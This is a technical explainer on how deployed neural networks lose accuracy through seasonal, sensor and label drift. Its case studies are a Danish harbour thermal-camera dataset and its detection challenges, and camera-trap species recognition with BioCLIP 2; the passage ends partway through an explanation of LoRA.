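# How deployed neural networks lose accuracy over time: seasons, ageing sensors and cultural change

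## What changes when a fixed model meets new data

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs match a collection of examples, and developers then deploy the network in a camera, a hospital or a website. After that the weights usually stay fixed, while the data keep changing. Snow covers the street that a camera films, sensors age, hospitals buy new scanners, and people change how they dress and write. Drift is any such change over time in the data that a deployed model receives. The usual worry is that drift lowers accuracy without anyone noticing.

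Developers measure a network's accuracy before release on examples they kept out of training. Those examples tend to come from the same months or years as the training data, so the score, called in-distribution performance, reflects accuracy on data from that period. How accurate the network remains later depends on how the data change. Some kinds of change do no harm, and a repair that works for one kind can be useless for another.

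### Inputs, class frequencies and right answers

Write x for an input, such as a photograph, and y for the right answer, such as "dog". At a given time t some pairs of input and answer are common and others rare, and P_t(x, y) is the probability of each pair at that time. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, a benchmark of datasets that changed naturally over the years, treat a training set as a weighted mixture of such distributions from different dates. Drift means that P_t differs between dates. The joint probability splits into two factors, in either of two ways:

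P_t(x, y) = P_t(x) · P_t(y | x)

P_t(x, y) = P_t(y) · P_t(x | y)

In covariate shift, P_t(x) changes but P_t(y | x) does not. A phone app that recognises pets receives more photographs of dogs in snow in January than in July, but the correct label for those photographs is the same in both months. In label shift, the class frequencies P_t(y) change but the distribution of inputs within each class, P_t(x | y), does not. For example, a clinic sees more influenza in winter, but the symptoms of influenza stay the same. Concept drift, in the narrow sense, is a change in the right answer for the same input. In a model that marks rental advertisements as "good value", the right answer depends on the current market. A two-room flat at 900 euros a month may have been poor value ten years ago and a bargain today, even though the advertisement is identical.

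Label shift is harder to separate from concept drift than these examples suggest, because it can also change P_t(y | x). Suppose 80% of influenza patients have a fever, and 10% of other patients do. In September, when 5% of patients have influenza, a feverish patient has it with probability 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.095), or about 30%. In January, when 30% of patients have influenza, that probability rises to 77%, although the disease looks the same. This still counts as label shift, because correcting the class frequencies is enough to fix the predictions without the model relearning what influenza looks like.

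The clinic can estimate the new frequency of influenza without any new diagnoses, using a method that Lipton, Wang and Smola proposed in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018). The method works from the classifier's own outputs. Suppose the classifier is the crude rule "fever means influenza", which 80% of patients with influenza and 10% of other patients trigger. If 31% of January's patients trigger it and q is the unknown share with influenza, then 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.31, which gives q = 0.3. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, but its confusion matrix (the table of how often it gives each answer for each true class) must be invertible. Here that only means that patients with and without influenza must trigger the rule at different rates. The label shift assumption must also hold, which is harder to check.

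The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) points out that covariate shift and label shift can occur together when every input has only one possible answer. An app that began receiving more photographs of dogs and fewer of cats would be an example of both. Holzinger and Colletti (2026) write in *Drift Happens* that the kinds of drift rarely occur alone.

The names used in the literature are also confusing. A table in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists "real concept drift", "conditional shift", "population drift" and "concept shift" as names for a change in P_t(y | x), but it also lists "concept shift" as a name for any sudden change. Other papers use "concept drift" for every kind of drift.

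### Seasons, trends and breaks

Drift also differs in how it develops over time. A new scanner causes sudden drift on an identifiable date. A lens that slowly yellows causes gradual drift in the broad sense of the term. Specialists call such a slow change through intermediate states "incremental" and reserve "gradual" for a period in which old and new conditions alternate until the new ones take over; the broad sense covers both. In recurring drift, an earlier condition returns, and *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (2026) gives the seasons as its example.

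These labels depend on how long and how closely someone has looked. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) makes the point about sudden drift: the term assumes quiet periods before and after the change, and without them a run of small sudden changes is hard to distinguish from one long period of drift. Seasons raise a similar difficulty. Suppose some quantity follows

y(t) = a + b·t + s(t)

where t counts years, b is the trend and s(t) is a seasonal pattern that repeats every year. In a record shorter than a year each calendar date occurs once, and a rise from February to June fits an upward trend as well as it fits spring. Two measurements exactly a year apart settle the matter in principle, because s cancels and the difference is b. In practice the second year may just have been an odd one, and it takes further years to find out.

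*CESNET-TIMESERIES 26* (Koumar, Hynek and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset long enough to separate seasonal changes in internet traffic from underlying growth. It covers 995 days, from October 2023 to June 2026, on a Czech network that links universities and other public institutions and serves about half a million people a day. The network carries about 16.7 terabytes on a teaching weekday. Daily traffic falls by 5.38 terabytes during the summer recess, while underlying growth adds 0.85 terabytes to the daily volume each year. An earlier release from the same network covered only 40 weeks, in which growth would add roughly 0.65 terabytes. That is less than the uncertainty in the seasonal estimates, so nobody could have separated the two. Over 2.7 years, growth reaches about 2.3 terabytes and is clearly distinguishable.

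The same limit appears in forecasting. On the traffic of one university-like institution, a simple seasonal model with 40 weeks of history had a median error of 1.37. With two full years of history and a term for the annual cycle, the error fell to 0.87. With two years of history and no annual term it was 1.39, so the extra data alone did not help. The annual term began to help at exactly one complete cycle of history and made forecasts worse with less. A second cycle also makes it possible to separate recurring changes from one-time events. In November 2023, a change to the address system of Eduroam, the universities' shared wireless network, raised the number of active addresses. The 40-week record was too short to show whether the increase would last, but the longer record shows that it was permanent. When Koumar and colleagues compared each year with the others, Christmas and the summer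 recess almost disappeared as anomalies, while the Eduroam increase remained.

If a model that processes outdoor images or hospital records loses accuracy between June and December, it may or may not recover by itself in spring. Its operators cannot tell from its first year in service whether the loss is seasonal.

### When the mix changes and nothing else does

Suppose a network is 95% accurate on summer images and 70% accurate on winter images. If 10% of its images are from winter, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 70 = 92.5%. If that share rises to 60%, its overall accuracy falls to 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70 = 80%, even though its accuracy within each season is the same. In general, its overall accuracy is (95 − 25w)%, where w is the winter share as a fraction. A monitor that records only overall accuracy will therefore show a decline in autumn and a recovery in spring, although the model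 hasn't changed.

The weak winter score may well come from the training data. If winter images were also a tenth of the training set, winter mistakes added little to the total error that training reduces. Developers can balance the data by collecting equal numbers of images from each season or by giving each winter image more weight. If the balanced network scored 92% in summer and 88% in winter (invented figures, like the others), its overall score would be 91.6% at a winter share of 10%, nearly a point worse than before, and 89.6% at a share of 60%, nearly ten points better. Balancing works here because the right answers have not changed, so the old winter labels are still valid. It cannot help if the training set has no winter images, and it will do little if the winter images are too dark for anyone to read.

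Balanced data can be suitable for training but misleading in the final test. In *High Time for Pathology AI*, Yousef, Attia and colleagues (2026) accept balancing when training on uncommon diagnoses, but warn that an evaluation of clinical usefulness has to account for how common each disease is. The same applies to the seasonal network. A test set with equal halves would give it a score of 82.5%, which would be wrong for both July and January.

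Balancing the data does not correct for concept drift. If 900 euros has gone from poor value to good value, every old advertisement at that price has the wrong label, and reweighting the advertisements does not correct their labels. Someone has to supply new ones. Monitoring the inputs also cannot reveal concept drift if their distribution stays the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) explains why. Any monitoring statistic that uses inputs alone is a function T(x), so if P_t(x) stays the same, the distribution of T(x) does too, whatever happens to P_t(y | x). This holds for every statistical test that compares recent inputs with older ones. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) describes the same limit: without labels, one can detect concept drift only when the inputs change along with it.

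### Random and chronological splits

Whether developers discover any of this before release depends on how they split their data. In a random split, they shuffle all the records and set some aside for testing, so the test score estimates performance on the same mixture of dates that the network was trained on. If the data cover 2020 to 2025, developers train and test the network on examples from every one of those years, and the score doesn't reveal any loss of accuracy caused by drift within that period. In a chronological split, they train the network on the earlier records and test it on the later ones, which resembles deployment, where the data are newer than the training data.

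A model can score much higher on a random split of its data than on a chronological one. Chittamuru, Akinturk and colleagues (2026), in *Time-Aware Validation of Machine Learning Fuel Consumption Models*, predicted the fuel use of a Canadian Coast Guard icebreaker from about 3.9 million measurements, taken once a second between August 2024 and June 2025. They scored models by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for a model that always predicts the average, and negative for anything worse. Random Forest and XGBoost, two methods that combine many decision trees, scored 0.99 and 0.98 on a random split, but −0.36 and −0.10 on a chronological split of the same records.

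Not all of that collapse is drift, though. A ship's state barely changes within a second, so a random split places a near-copy of almost every test record in the training set. A model can score well by looking up that near-copy, and this inflated the random-split scores of the models that later failed. Simple linear models, which cannot memorise in this way, did better on the chronological split than on the random one.

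The gap can also be small. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, trained two neural networks to predict clicks on ten days of online advertisements. Liu measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one; guessing scores 0.5. Both models scored about 0.014 higher on the random split than on the day right after the training window, perhaps partly because the random split also left more data for training. When Liu moved the window forward by one day, the difference shrank to less than 0.001 in either direction. Two and three days further on, it was again 0.009 or more. A single chronological split therefore shows only how a model did on one stretch of future data, which may have been easy or from the wrong season.

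### The drift matrix

A remedy is to make the cut at many dates. Holzinger and Colletti divide the timeline into periods and train one model for each, always on all the data up to that point. They test every model on every period. The results form a drift matrix, whose entry M_ij is the score of the model trained through period i and tested on period j. Here is an invented example with three periods and accuracy in per cent:

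| | Tested on period 1 | Tested on period 2 | Tested on period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained through period 1 | 94 | 86 | 78 |
| Trained through period 2 | 93 | 93 | 85 |
| Trained through period 3 | 92 | 92 | 93 |

The diagonal holds the in-distribution scores, measured on records that the developers held back from each period. These scores average 93.3. The scores to the right of the diagonal (86, 78 and 85) are for later periods and average 83. Holzinger and Colletti call the difference, here 10.3 points, the decay.

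The individual entries are more informative than the averages. Along the top row, one model's accuracy falls from 94 to 86 to 78 as it ages. Down the last column, the test data stay the same while the training data become more recent, and accuracy rises from 78 to 85 to 93. The top row could fall without any ageing if period 3 were harder than period 1, but the last entry in the column rules that out, since an up-to-date model gets 93 on the same images. The later models also have more training data, so the rise down the column somewhat overstates the benefit of newer data.

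Recurring drift produces a different pattern. If the periods were a summer, a winter and a second summer, the top row might read 94, 80, 93, and the right response would be to train on more winter images rather than to retrain constantly. Concept drift can appear below the diagonal. A model trained on old and new answers to the same question cannot fit both, so its score on old periods may drop as the new labels accumulate. In the invented table the drop is only two points, which would suggest the right answers have hardly changed.

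### Do 91% of models degrade?

*Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022), the source of the best-known number on the subject, trained four standard kinds of model (a penalised linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosting model and a small neural network, a multilayer perceptron) on each of 32 datasets, which makes 128 pairs. Two datasets concerned the weather in Basel, four the waiting times in hospital outpatient facilities, fifteen the departure delays at US airports and eleven the closing prices of individual stocks. The study excluded any dataset with abrupt changes in the quantity to predict, and kept only pairs whose initial predictions were good, with an R² between 0.7 and 0.9.

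They then simulated deployment 20,000 times. Each simulation picked a random date t₀, trained the model on the year before it, and tested the model again after a further random delay dT. The measure of ageing was the relative error

E_rel(dT) = MSE(t₀ + dT) / MSE(t₀)

where MSE is the mean squared error. A value of 1 means that the model is as good as on the day of its release, and a value of 2 means that its squared error has doubled. Vela and colleagues reported "temporal model degradation" in 91% of the pairs, or about 116 of the 128.

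The paper gives no numerical threshold for the 91% count. It uses a limit of 2 only in a later illustration of how long models stay accurate. So the 91% includes pairs whose error rose gradually, pairs whose error rose sharply after a good first year, and pairs whose typical error held steady while the spread around it widened. The pairs are also not independent, because 26 of the 32 datasets come from airports or stocks.

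On the same weather data, the linear model stayed accurate for years, while the neural network began to fail after about one. A network trained on only three months of weather had larger seasonal swings in its error than one trained on a full year. Vela and colleagues conclude from such contrasts that ageing is separate from drift in the data. That seems too strong, because a fixed model's expected error cannot change unless the data distribution P_t(x, y) changes. The contrasts do show that the same drift can make one model fail while another stays accurate, so measuring drift alone will not predict how much accuracy a model loses.

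The 91% figure lost its qualifications as it was repeated. NannyML, which sells monitoring software, put it in the title of a 2023 post, *91% of ML Models Degrade in Time*, though the text of the post attributes it to one experiment. On a later sales page, *Model Monitoring for Finance*, NannyML states without qualification that "91% of AI models deteriorate overtime", but the 128 pairs were not a sample of the models in use.

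The figure is even less informative about today's large networks. The only neural networks in the study were small and were trained on a single year of tabular data to predict a single number. Modern image and language models are typically pretrained on vast, varied collections that may span decades, and the experiment could not test whether this slows their ageing. There are signs that it sometimes does. On Amazon product reviews, Holzinger and Colletti found that the error of recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, grew by up to 0.128 on future reviews, compared with 0.043 for the steadiest pretrained language model, although that model was less accurate to begin with.

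Koumar and colleagues trained a seasonal forecasting model on the first full year of 40 series of Czech traffic records, then used it for 20 months without retraining. Its median percentage error rose from 25.5% to 123.9%. The same kind of model, retrained every 30 days on the most recent year of data, stayed near 29.5%. After about ten weeks, the fixed model's error was already 50% higher.

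## A thermal camera over a Danish harbour through the seasons

In 2020 and 2021 a fixed camera filmed the harbour front in Aalborg, Denmark, and researchers used the recordings to measure how much accuracy neural networks lose when the season changes. Instead of visible light, the camera records the infrared radiation that all objects give off, which at ordinary outdoor temperatures is strongest at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres. *U2OF* (Kocan and Winter, 2024), a master's thesis from Aalborg University, explains how the most common type of thermal camera turns this radiation into a picture. A lens focuses the radiation on a grid of tiny elements called microbolometers. The radiation warms each element, which changes its electrical resistance, and the camera converts the resistances into a greyscale image. Such a camera works at night, and because it records little facial detail, it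 makes complying with European privacy law easier.

### Why people turn from bright to dark

The Aalborg camera is a relative one. It shows the coldest things in view as dark and the warmest as bright, without recording what their temperatures are. In a simplified form, the brightness of a point at temperature T is

brightness = (T − T_min) / (T_max − T_min)

where T_min and T_max are the lowest and highest temperatures in view, 0 is black and 1 is white. Suppose a winter scene ranges from −5 °C to 20 °C. A coat with a surface temperature of 15 °C has a brightness of 0.8, and the quay at 0 °C has a brightness of 0.2. In a summer scene that ranges from 15 °C to 45 °C, a shirt at 30 °C comes out at 0.5 and sunlit paving at 42 °C at 0.9. (The temperatures are invented.) The person is warmer in summer than in winter but is now darker than the ground.

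An absolute camera assigns a temperature to every pixel, so a surface at 30 °C always looks the same. It would not remove the reversal, because the paving really is hotter than the shirt. Absolute cameras also cost much more, and most deployed systems use relative ones. *Who Cares about the Weather?* (2023) reports that the Aalborg camera, which was relative, routinely readjusted itself, so two images taken in the same weather can look different.

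The seasonal change in this camera's images is mainly covariate shift, because an image labelled correctly in February would have the same label in August. Most of the papers on the camera call the change "concept drift".

### One camera, eight months

Nikolov, Philipsen and colleagues (2021) published the recordings as the Long-term Thermal Drift dataset in *Seasons in Drift*. It contains 298 hours of video in two-minute clips, one every half hour, at a resolution of 384 by 288 pixels. Each clip comes with measurements of temperature, humidity, rain, wind and sunshine from the Danish Meteorological Institute.

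The training data came from the coldest day (13 February), the week that began on that day, or the whole of February. The test data came from January (about as cold as February), April and August. Each training set had 5,000 frames for networks that need no labels and 100 for networks that need the people in each frame marked by hand, so the longer periods offered more variety but not more data.

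The camera recorded from May to September 2020 and from January to May 2021. The August test images are therefore six months older than the February training images, so the split is not quite chronological. The experiment measures how well a network trained on winter images performs in other seasons. Because no test season occurs twice, it cannot separate the effects of the seasons from those of slow changes in the camera.

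### What the six networks lost

Two of the six networks, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, were object detectors, which draw boxes around people. Under their score, mAP50, a predicted box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a labelled box is at least 0.5. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, a distant person might fill a box 10 pixels wide and 20 pixels tall. If the predicted box is the same size but 3 pixels to one side, the two boxes share 140 of the 260 pixels they cover. The IoU is 0.54, so the prediction is correct. If it is 4 pixels to the side, the IoU falls to 0.43 and the prediction counts as a false detection.

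The detector also gives each box a confidence. As the confidence threshold falls, the detector finds more of the people (higher recall), but usually a smaller share of its boxes is correct (lower precision). Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP50 is the mean of the average precision over all classes. With people as the only class, mAP50 is the average precision for people, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

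The other four networks produce images. An autoencoder compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it, and its error is the mean squared difference between the original pixels and the reconstructed ones. Images unlike those in training usually come out worse. Nikolov and colleagues tested a simple convolutional autoencoder, a more elaborate one called VQVAE2, and two versions of the anomaly detector MNAD. One version of MNAD reconstructs the current frame, and the other predicts it from the four frames before. These are the results after training on all of February:

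| Network | Measure | January | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | mAP50 (higher is better) | 0.793 | 0.486 | 0.483 |
| Faster R-CNN | mAP50 (higher is better) | 0.640 | 0.256 | 0.318 |
| Simple autoencoder | Error (lower is better) | 0.0042 | 0.0109 | 0.0147 |
| VQVAE2 | Error (lower is better) | 0.0021 | 0.0039 | 0.0035 |
| MNAD, reconstructing | Error (lower is better) | 0.0015 | 0.0041 | 0.0048 |
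| MNAD, predicting | Error (lower is better) | 0.0007 | 0.0006 | 0.0007 |

From January to April, YOLOv5 lost 39% of its score and Faster R-CNN lost 60%. Warmth alone cannot explain these drops. On average, April was only five degrees warmer than February and August was more than seventeen degrees warmer, yet neither detector did clearly worse in August than in April. April was the most humid month in the weather records and by far the rainiest.

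The error of MNAD's predictive version hardly changed because its task barely depends on the season. With a fixed camera, most of each frame is the same background as in the frames before it. Nikolov and colleagues attribute the steady error to the network's skip connections, which carry fine detail directly from the input to the output. The network can copy an August quay about as well as a February one. The experiment did not measure whether it would still recognise an unusual event in August, and the steady error does not show that it would.

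Nikolov and colleagues conclude that the more varied training data from a week or a month produced better and more stable models in every case. This is true of the simple autoencoder, whose August error fell from 0.0242 with one day of training data to 0.0147 with a month, but not of the detectors. YOLOv5 scored 0.539 in April and 0.524 in August when trained on the single coldest day, better than when trained on frames from all of February. Faster R-CNN also did better with the single day in every test month. With only 100 training frames and 100 test frames per month, these differences may be noise.

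### Which weather went with the errors

Temperature and humidity were most strongly linked to the errors overall, followed by whether it was day or night and the amount of movement in the scene. Wind and rain mattered little. For the simple autoencoder, the correlation between error and temperature was 0.68, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. For YOLOv5's score on individual images it was only 0.26, so temperature accounted for about 7% of the variation. The predictive MNAD's error had a correlation of 0.68 with movement in the scene and no significant linear correlation with temperature.

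Nikolov and colleagues also ran Granger tests, which check whether past values of one quantity help predict another. Temperature helped predict the simple autoencoder's error in all three versions of the test, but did not help predict Faster R-CNN's score in any of them. Even the strong correlations do not establish the cause, because the test images come from three separate months, and warm and cold images also differ in the height of the sun, people's clothes and the number of people outdoors.

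### The alarm of 5 March

Operators of a surveillance camera seldom have fresh labels with which to check its detector. Nikolov and colleagues therefore built an alarm that needs none:

1. They trained the simple autoencoder on February images and recorded its error on each of them.
2. They described each image by four numbers: this error, the temperature, the humidity, and whether it was day or night.
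3. They trained two outlier detectors on the February descriptions. An isolation forest splits the data at random values and treats a point as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the training points and flags whatever falls outside.
4. They ran both on every day in the dataset and looked for the first seven consecutive days in which both flagged many outliers. That gave 5 March.
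5. They sampled new training images from the week that followed, added them to the February images and retrained the networks.

The alarm works without labels, but someone had to mark the people in 100 frames from March before the object detectors could learn from those frames.

It is unclear how much the autoencoder contributed. Three of the four numbers come from a weather station and a clock, and the average temperature rose from −0.5 °C in February to 3.8 °C in March. Temperature alone might have triggered the alarm at about the same time, but Nikolov and colleagues did not test the alarm without the autoencoder. They also give no numerical threshold for "many" outliers and tested only one alarm, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

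Autoencoder error is also a poor measure of how much accuracy a detector has lost. Between April and August the simple autoencoder's error rose by another 35%, while YOLOv5's score stayed the same and Faster R-CNN's improved. The error can indicate that the images have changed, but an operator who used it to estimate lost accuracy would have expected the detectors to do much worse in August than in April.

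### Did the March images help because they came from March?

After retraining, every network did as well as before or better in every month. YOLOv5 improved the most of the two object detectors:

| Detector and training data | January | April | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5, February | 0.793 | 0.486 | 0.483 |
| YOLOv5, February and March | 0.869 | 0.664 | 0.611 |
| Faster R-CNN, February | 0.640 | 0.256 | 0.318 |
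| Faster R-CNN, February and March | 0.699 | 0.391 | 0.338 |

The retrained networks had twice as much data (200 labelled frames instead of 100 for the detectors), which alone could have improved them. The January results suggest that it did. YOLOv5 gained 0.076 that month, although January was as cold as February and images from a milder month should not have been especially useful. If doubling the data added roughly that much in every month, the March conditions account for about 0.10 of YOLOv5's April gain and 0.05 of its August gain. This estimate is crude, because a detector that already scores 0.793 has less room to improve than one at 0.486.

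In August, the retrained Faster R-CNN scored 0.338, almost the same as the 0.337 it had reached with 100 frames from the single coldest day in February. The April gains are more convincing because they are larger than the differences caused by choosing another set of February frames, and because March was close to April in temperature.

The results support the conclusion that 100 more labelled frames, taken a few weeks after the original ones, recovered more than half of what YOLOv5 had lost between January and April. They don't show that the alarm picked a good week. Testing that would have required a version with 100 extra February frames and several versions with a week chosen at random. A random week in May or June might have helped more in August than the week after 5 March did.

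### A contest over more months

The next experiment, the 2022 ChaLearn Seasons in Drift challenge, had far more labels. Its organisers extended the dataset to 1,689 clips from 188 days and marked the people, bicycles, motorcycles and vehicles in them. ChaLearn's *Long-Term Thermal Imaging (LTD, ECCV'22)* lists 1,069,247 frames, 79% of them empty, and almost 6.9 million bounding boxes. About 97% of the boxes around people cover less area than a square of 32 by 32 pixels, so an error of a few pixels often decides whether a detection counts as correct.

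Johansen, Jacques Junior and colleagues (2023), in *ChaLearn LAP Seasons in Drift Challenge*, report the results. Teams again trained on a February day, week or month, and the organisers tested them on eight other months. Their score averaged mAP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. It is much stricter than mAP50, so the numbers are not comparable with those of 2021. After training on all of February, the official YOLOv5 baseline and the winning team, GroundTruth, scored as follows:

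| | Jan | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug | Sep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.307 | 0.285 | 0.204 | 0.156 | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.194 | 0.183 |
| GroundTruth | 0.414 | 0.373 | 0.341 | 0.303 | 0.293 | 0.257 | 0.311 | 0.478 |

Both detectors performed worst in July and improved in August, which is consistent with recurring drift. GroundTruth scored higher in September than in January. The official ranking gave more weight to months further from February, on the assumption that they had drifted further, but the July low does not fit a steady decline in accuracy with distance from February.

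GroundTruth combined two large pretrained detectors and linked detections across neighbouring frames, so that a clear view of a person could support a doubtful one. This raised the score in every month but barely reduced the seasonal loss in absolute terms. By July, the baseline's score had fallen by 0.163 (53%) from its January level, and GroundTruth's by 0.158 (38%).

In the contest, the baseline's weighted score rose from 0.087 with a day of training data to 0.159 with a week and 0.196 with a month, though the longer periods also contained more frames. The runner-up, heboyong, found that its detector did no better with a month than with a week, so it used only the week. Johansen and colleagues take this as a sign that variety matters more than quantity, since adding more frames from a winter month adds no summer images.

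They also found that detectors scored better as humidity rose, and suggest this is because an overcast sky makes the scene more uniform. Another possible reason is that January and February were among the more humid months, so humid test images may have looked more like the training images.

### LTDv2 and the use of weather data

*LTDv2* (Parola, Aakerberg and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark with more than a million frames from nine months, almost seven million annotations and detailed weather records. Its totals nearly match those of the 2022 contest, so it does not appear to add a second summer or winter. Kocan and Winter also found people without boxes in some frames of the Long-term Thermal Drift data, and a detector loses points for finding them.

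*Who Cares about the Weather?* found that detectors did not improve when they were also trained to predict the weather, an indirect way of making them account for it. The training data covered all seasons. YOLOv5 scored an mAP50 of 0.604 without the extra task, 0.584 when it also predicted temperature and 0.493 when it also predicted humidity.

In *Meta-token Learning for Thermal Object Detection with Transformers*, Parola, Johansen and colleagues instead gave the detector the weather readings as an additional input. One detector, DETR, scored 0.469 without the readings, 0.488 with a single set and 0.525 with seven hours of them. When the researchers replaced the single set with a row of ones in both training and testing, DETR still scored 0.482, so about two thirds of the first gain came from the extra parameters rather than the weather. Even DETR's best score was well below that of the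 plain YOLOv5.

A different approach is to choose among several specialised networks for each image. In *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection via Appearance-Guided Mixture of Experts*, Aakerberg, Nasrollahi and Moeslund (2026) grouped training images by appearance, trained a network on each group, and added a small router that sends each new image to the networks best suited to it. On LTDv2, this system reached higher peak accuracy than a single larger network and ranked more consistently from month to month.

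Seasonal losses persist in the newest results. Fourteen teams reached the final phase of a second contest, on LTDv2, and *Robust Thermal Image Object Detection Challenge* (Johansen, Parola and colleagues, 2026) reports failures that depended on the month. In *Seasonally Robust Thermal Object Detection*, Zaben and Islam (2026) adapted a newer detector, YOLOv11, to greyscale heat images. They removed the random colour changes that training normally applies to photographs, which make no sense for such images, and kept the random changes in brightness. Their detector's weighted score was 0.448, against 0.429 for the official baseline. Its mAP50 was 0.610 in February but only 0.438 in April, although the 2022 winner had done better in April than in any month from May to August.

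## Wildlife cameras that stay at one site

To find out which animals live in a place, ecologists leave camera traps there for months or years. These cameras take pictures automatically when an animal passes. Reyserhove, Norton and Desmet (2023), in *Best Practices for Managing and Publishing Camera Trap Data*, explain that traditional camera traps have a passive infrared sensor, and that many models take a burst of pictures at each trigger, such as ten taken one second apart. The method barely disturbs the animals and works for rare species in remote places. A project can produce millions of pictures, so ecologists want neural networks to identify the species in them.

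The scene around a fixed camera changes with the seasons. Grass grows until it hides small animals, trees lose their leaves, and the light differs between wet and dry months. These changes alter the backgrounds but not the correct labels, so they are covariate shift. Migration changes the mix of species. A herd can fill a camera's pictures for a few weeks and then stay away for most of the year, which is label shift if the animals look the same. The detectors at the Danish harbour mostly had to find people, whereas a network for camera traps has to tell many species apart, some of which appear only a few times a year.

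### 546 cameras, one month at a time

Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, built a benchmark called StreamTrap from 546 cameras in 17 public collections. An earlier version, *Continually Adapt or Not (CAN)?* (2025), used the same number of cameras from the same source. The test follows each camera separately:

1. Divide the camera's record into 30-day intervals, and merge any interval that has fewer than 200 images with a neighbour.
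2. Within each interval, set aside test images with equal numbers of each species. Keep every burst together, because its pictures are near-copies of each other.
3. After each interval, update the model with the labelled training images from all intervals so far.
4. Test the updated model on the next interval.

In a drift matrix, these scores would be the entries immediately to the right of the diagonal.

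The measure is balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on each species. A model that recognises 95% of zebras and 40% of aardvarks scores 67.5%, however many zebras there are. If the same species appear next month in different numbers but look the same, a fixed model's expected score does not change. The changing mix can still lower the score of a model that is updated, because it determines which species the model has had a chance to learn.

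StreamTrap covers busy cameras and fairly common animals. Jeon and colleagues kept only cameras with more than 1,000 usable images over at least six months, and their main test excludes species with fewer than ten images in an interval. Their filters removed 80% of the images in the original collections (about 42% showed no animal) and 89% of the cameras.

### BioCLIP 2 without local training

A foundation model is a large model that developers pretrain on broad data and then use for many tasks. *BioCLIP 2* (Gu, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) describes one trained on 214 million images of living things, about 618,000 (0.3%) of them from camera traps. The model turns an image into a list of numbers and a species name into another list of the same length. Training moves each image's list closer to the list for its own species and further from the lists for other species.

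This allows zero-shot use, which means using the model on a task without training it on examples of that task. If f(x) is the list for a picture and w_c is the list for the name of species c, the model chooses the species with the largest

η_c = w_c · f(x)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. An ecologist only has to supply the names.

Used this way, BioCLIP 2 averaged 84.3% balanced accuracy across the 546 cameras. It exceeded 90% at 161 of them and scored between 50% and 80% at 162. Jeon and colleagues tried to use the model's average confidence in its answers to predict where it would be accurate. Confidence and accuracy were moderately correlated, but many cameras did not fit the pattern.

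The good results depend on giving the model a short list of the species to expect at each camera, as Jeon and colleagues did. On ten randomly chosen cameras, zero-shot accuracy fell from 82.5% to 37.8% when the model had to choose among all 1,096 classes in the benchmark. Accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 76.7% for a model that had also trained on each camera's earlier images. On these cameras, local training therefore raised accuracy by about one percentage point for an ecologist who already knew the local species and by 39 points for one who did not.

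### Fine-tuning that made the model worse

When a pretrained model does poorly at a site, the obvious remedy is fine-tuning, or further training on data from the task at hand. Jeon and colleagues tried this on 20 cameras chosen to cover a wide range of zero-shot accuracies:

| Model | Training images from the site | Average balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BioCLIP 2, zero-shot | None | 75.8% |
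| Plain fine-tuning | All earlier intervals | 53.2% |
| Fine-tuning with the recommended recipe | All earlier intervals | 82.2% |
| Reference model with the same recipe | All intervals, including later ones | 90.4% |

Plain fine-tuning did worse than no fine-tuning at all 20 cameras. At one of them, accuracy fell from 66.0% to 11.4%.

One cause is class imbalance. A camera trap photographs whatever walks past, and on average two species account for about 71% of a camera's images. The two most common species have about 4,500 images between them, and the two rarest have about 49. A network trained on such data learns to predict a common species when an image is ambiguous. It can also memorise the few images of a rare species, including their backgrounds, without learning to recognise the animal in a different setting.

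Training can also make the model worse at recognising species that have not yet appeared at the site. Each training step raises the score of the correct species and lowers the scores of the others. A species with no training images only has its score lowered, so the updated model may no longer identify it when it does appear, even if BioCLIP 2 recognised it well at the start.

### Balanced softmax and LoRA

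The recommended recipe has two parts. The first changes the loss, the quantity that training reduces. A classifier normally converts its scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(c | x) = e^(η_c) / Σ_k e^(η_k)

Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, showed that this gives biased results when the training classes are unequal and the test classes are equal. Their balanced softmax multiplies each term by n_c, the number of training images of class c. For an image whose correct class is y, the loss becomes

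loss = −log( n_y e^(η_y) / Σ_c n_c e^(η_c) )

Suppose a site has 900 training images of impala and 100 of bushbuck (invented figures), and that both species are equally likely to appear as the same blurred shape in a dusk picture. Nine out of ten training pictures with that shape then show impala. With the ordinary softmax, the network learns to score impala higher by ln 9, or about 2.2, which gives it a probability of 90%. With the balanced softmax, the formula used in training already includes the nine-to-one ratio of the counts, so the network learns equal scores. The formula used after training omits the counts, so each species gets 50%.

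The balanced softmax thus corrects for label shift between a lopsided training set and an evenly mixed test set like StreamTrap's. In the field, nine out of ten such dusk pictures may show impala. An ecologist who wants the fewest errors overall would then be better off with the 90% estimate, while one looking for rare animals would prefer the balanced version.

The second part, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), limits how much fine-tuning can alter the network. It freezes a matrix of weights W and adds the product of two thin matrices:

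W′ = W + BA

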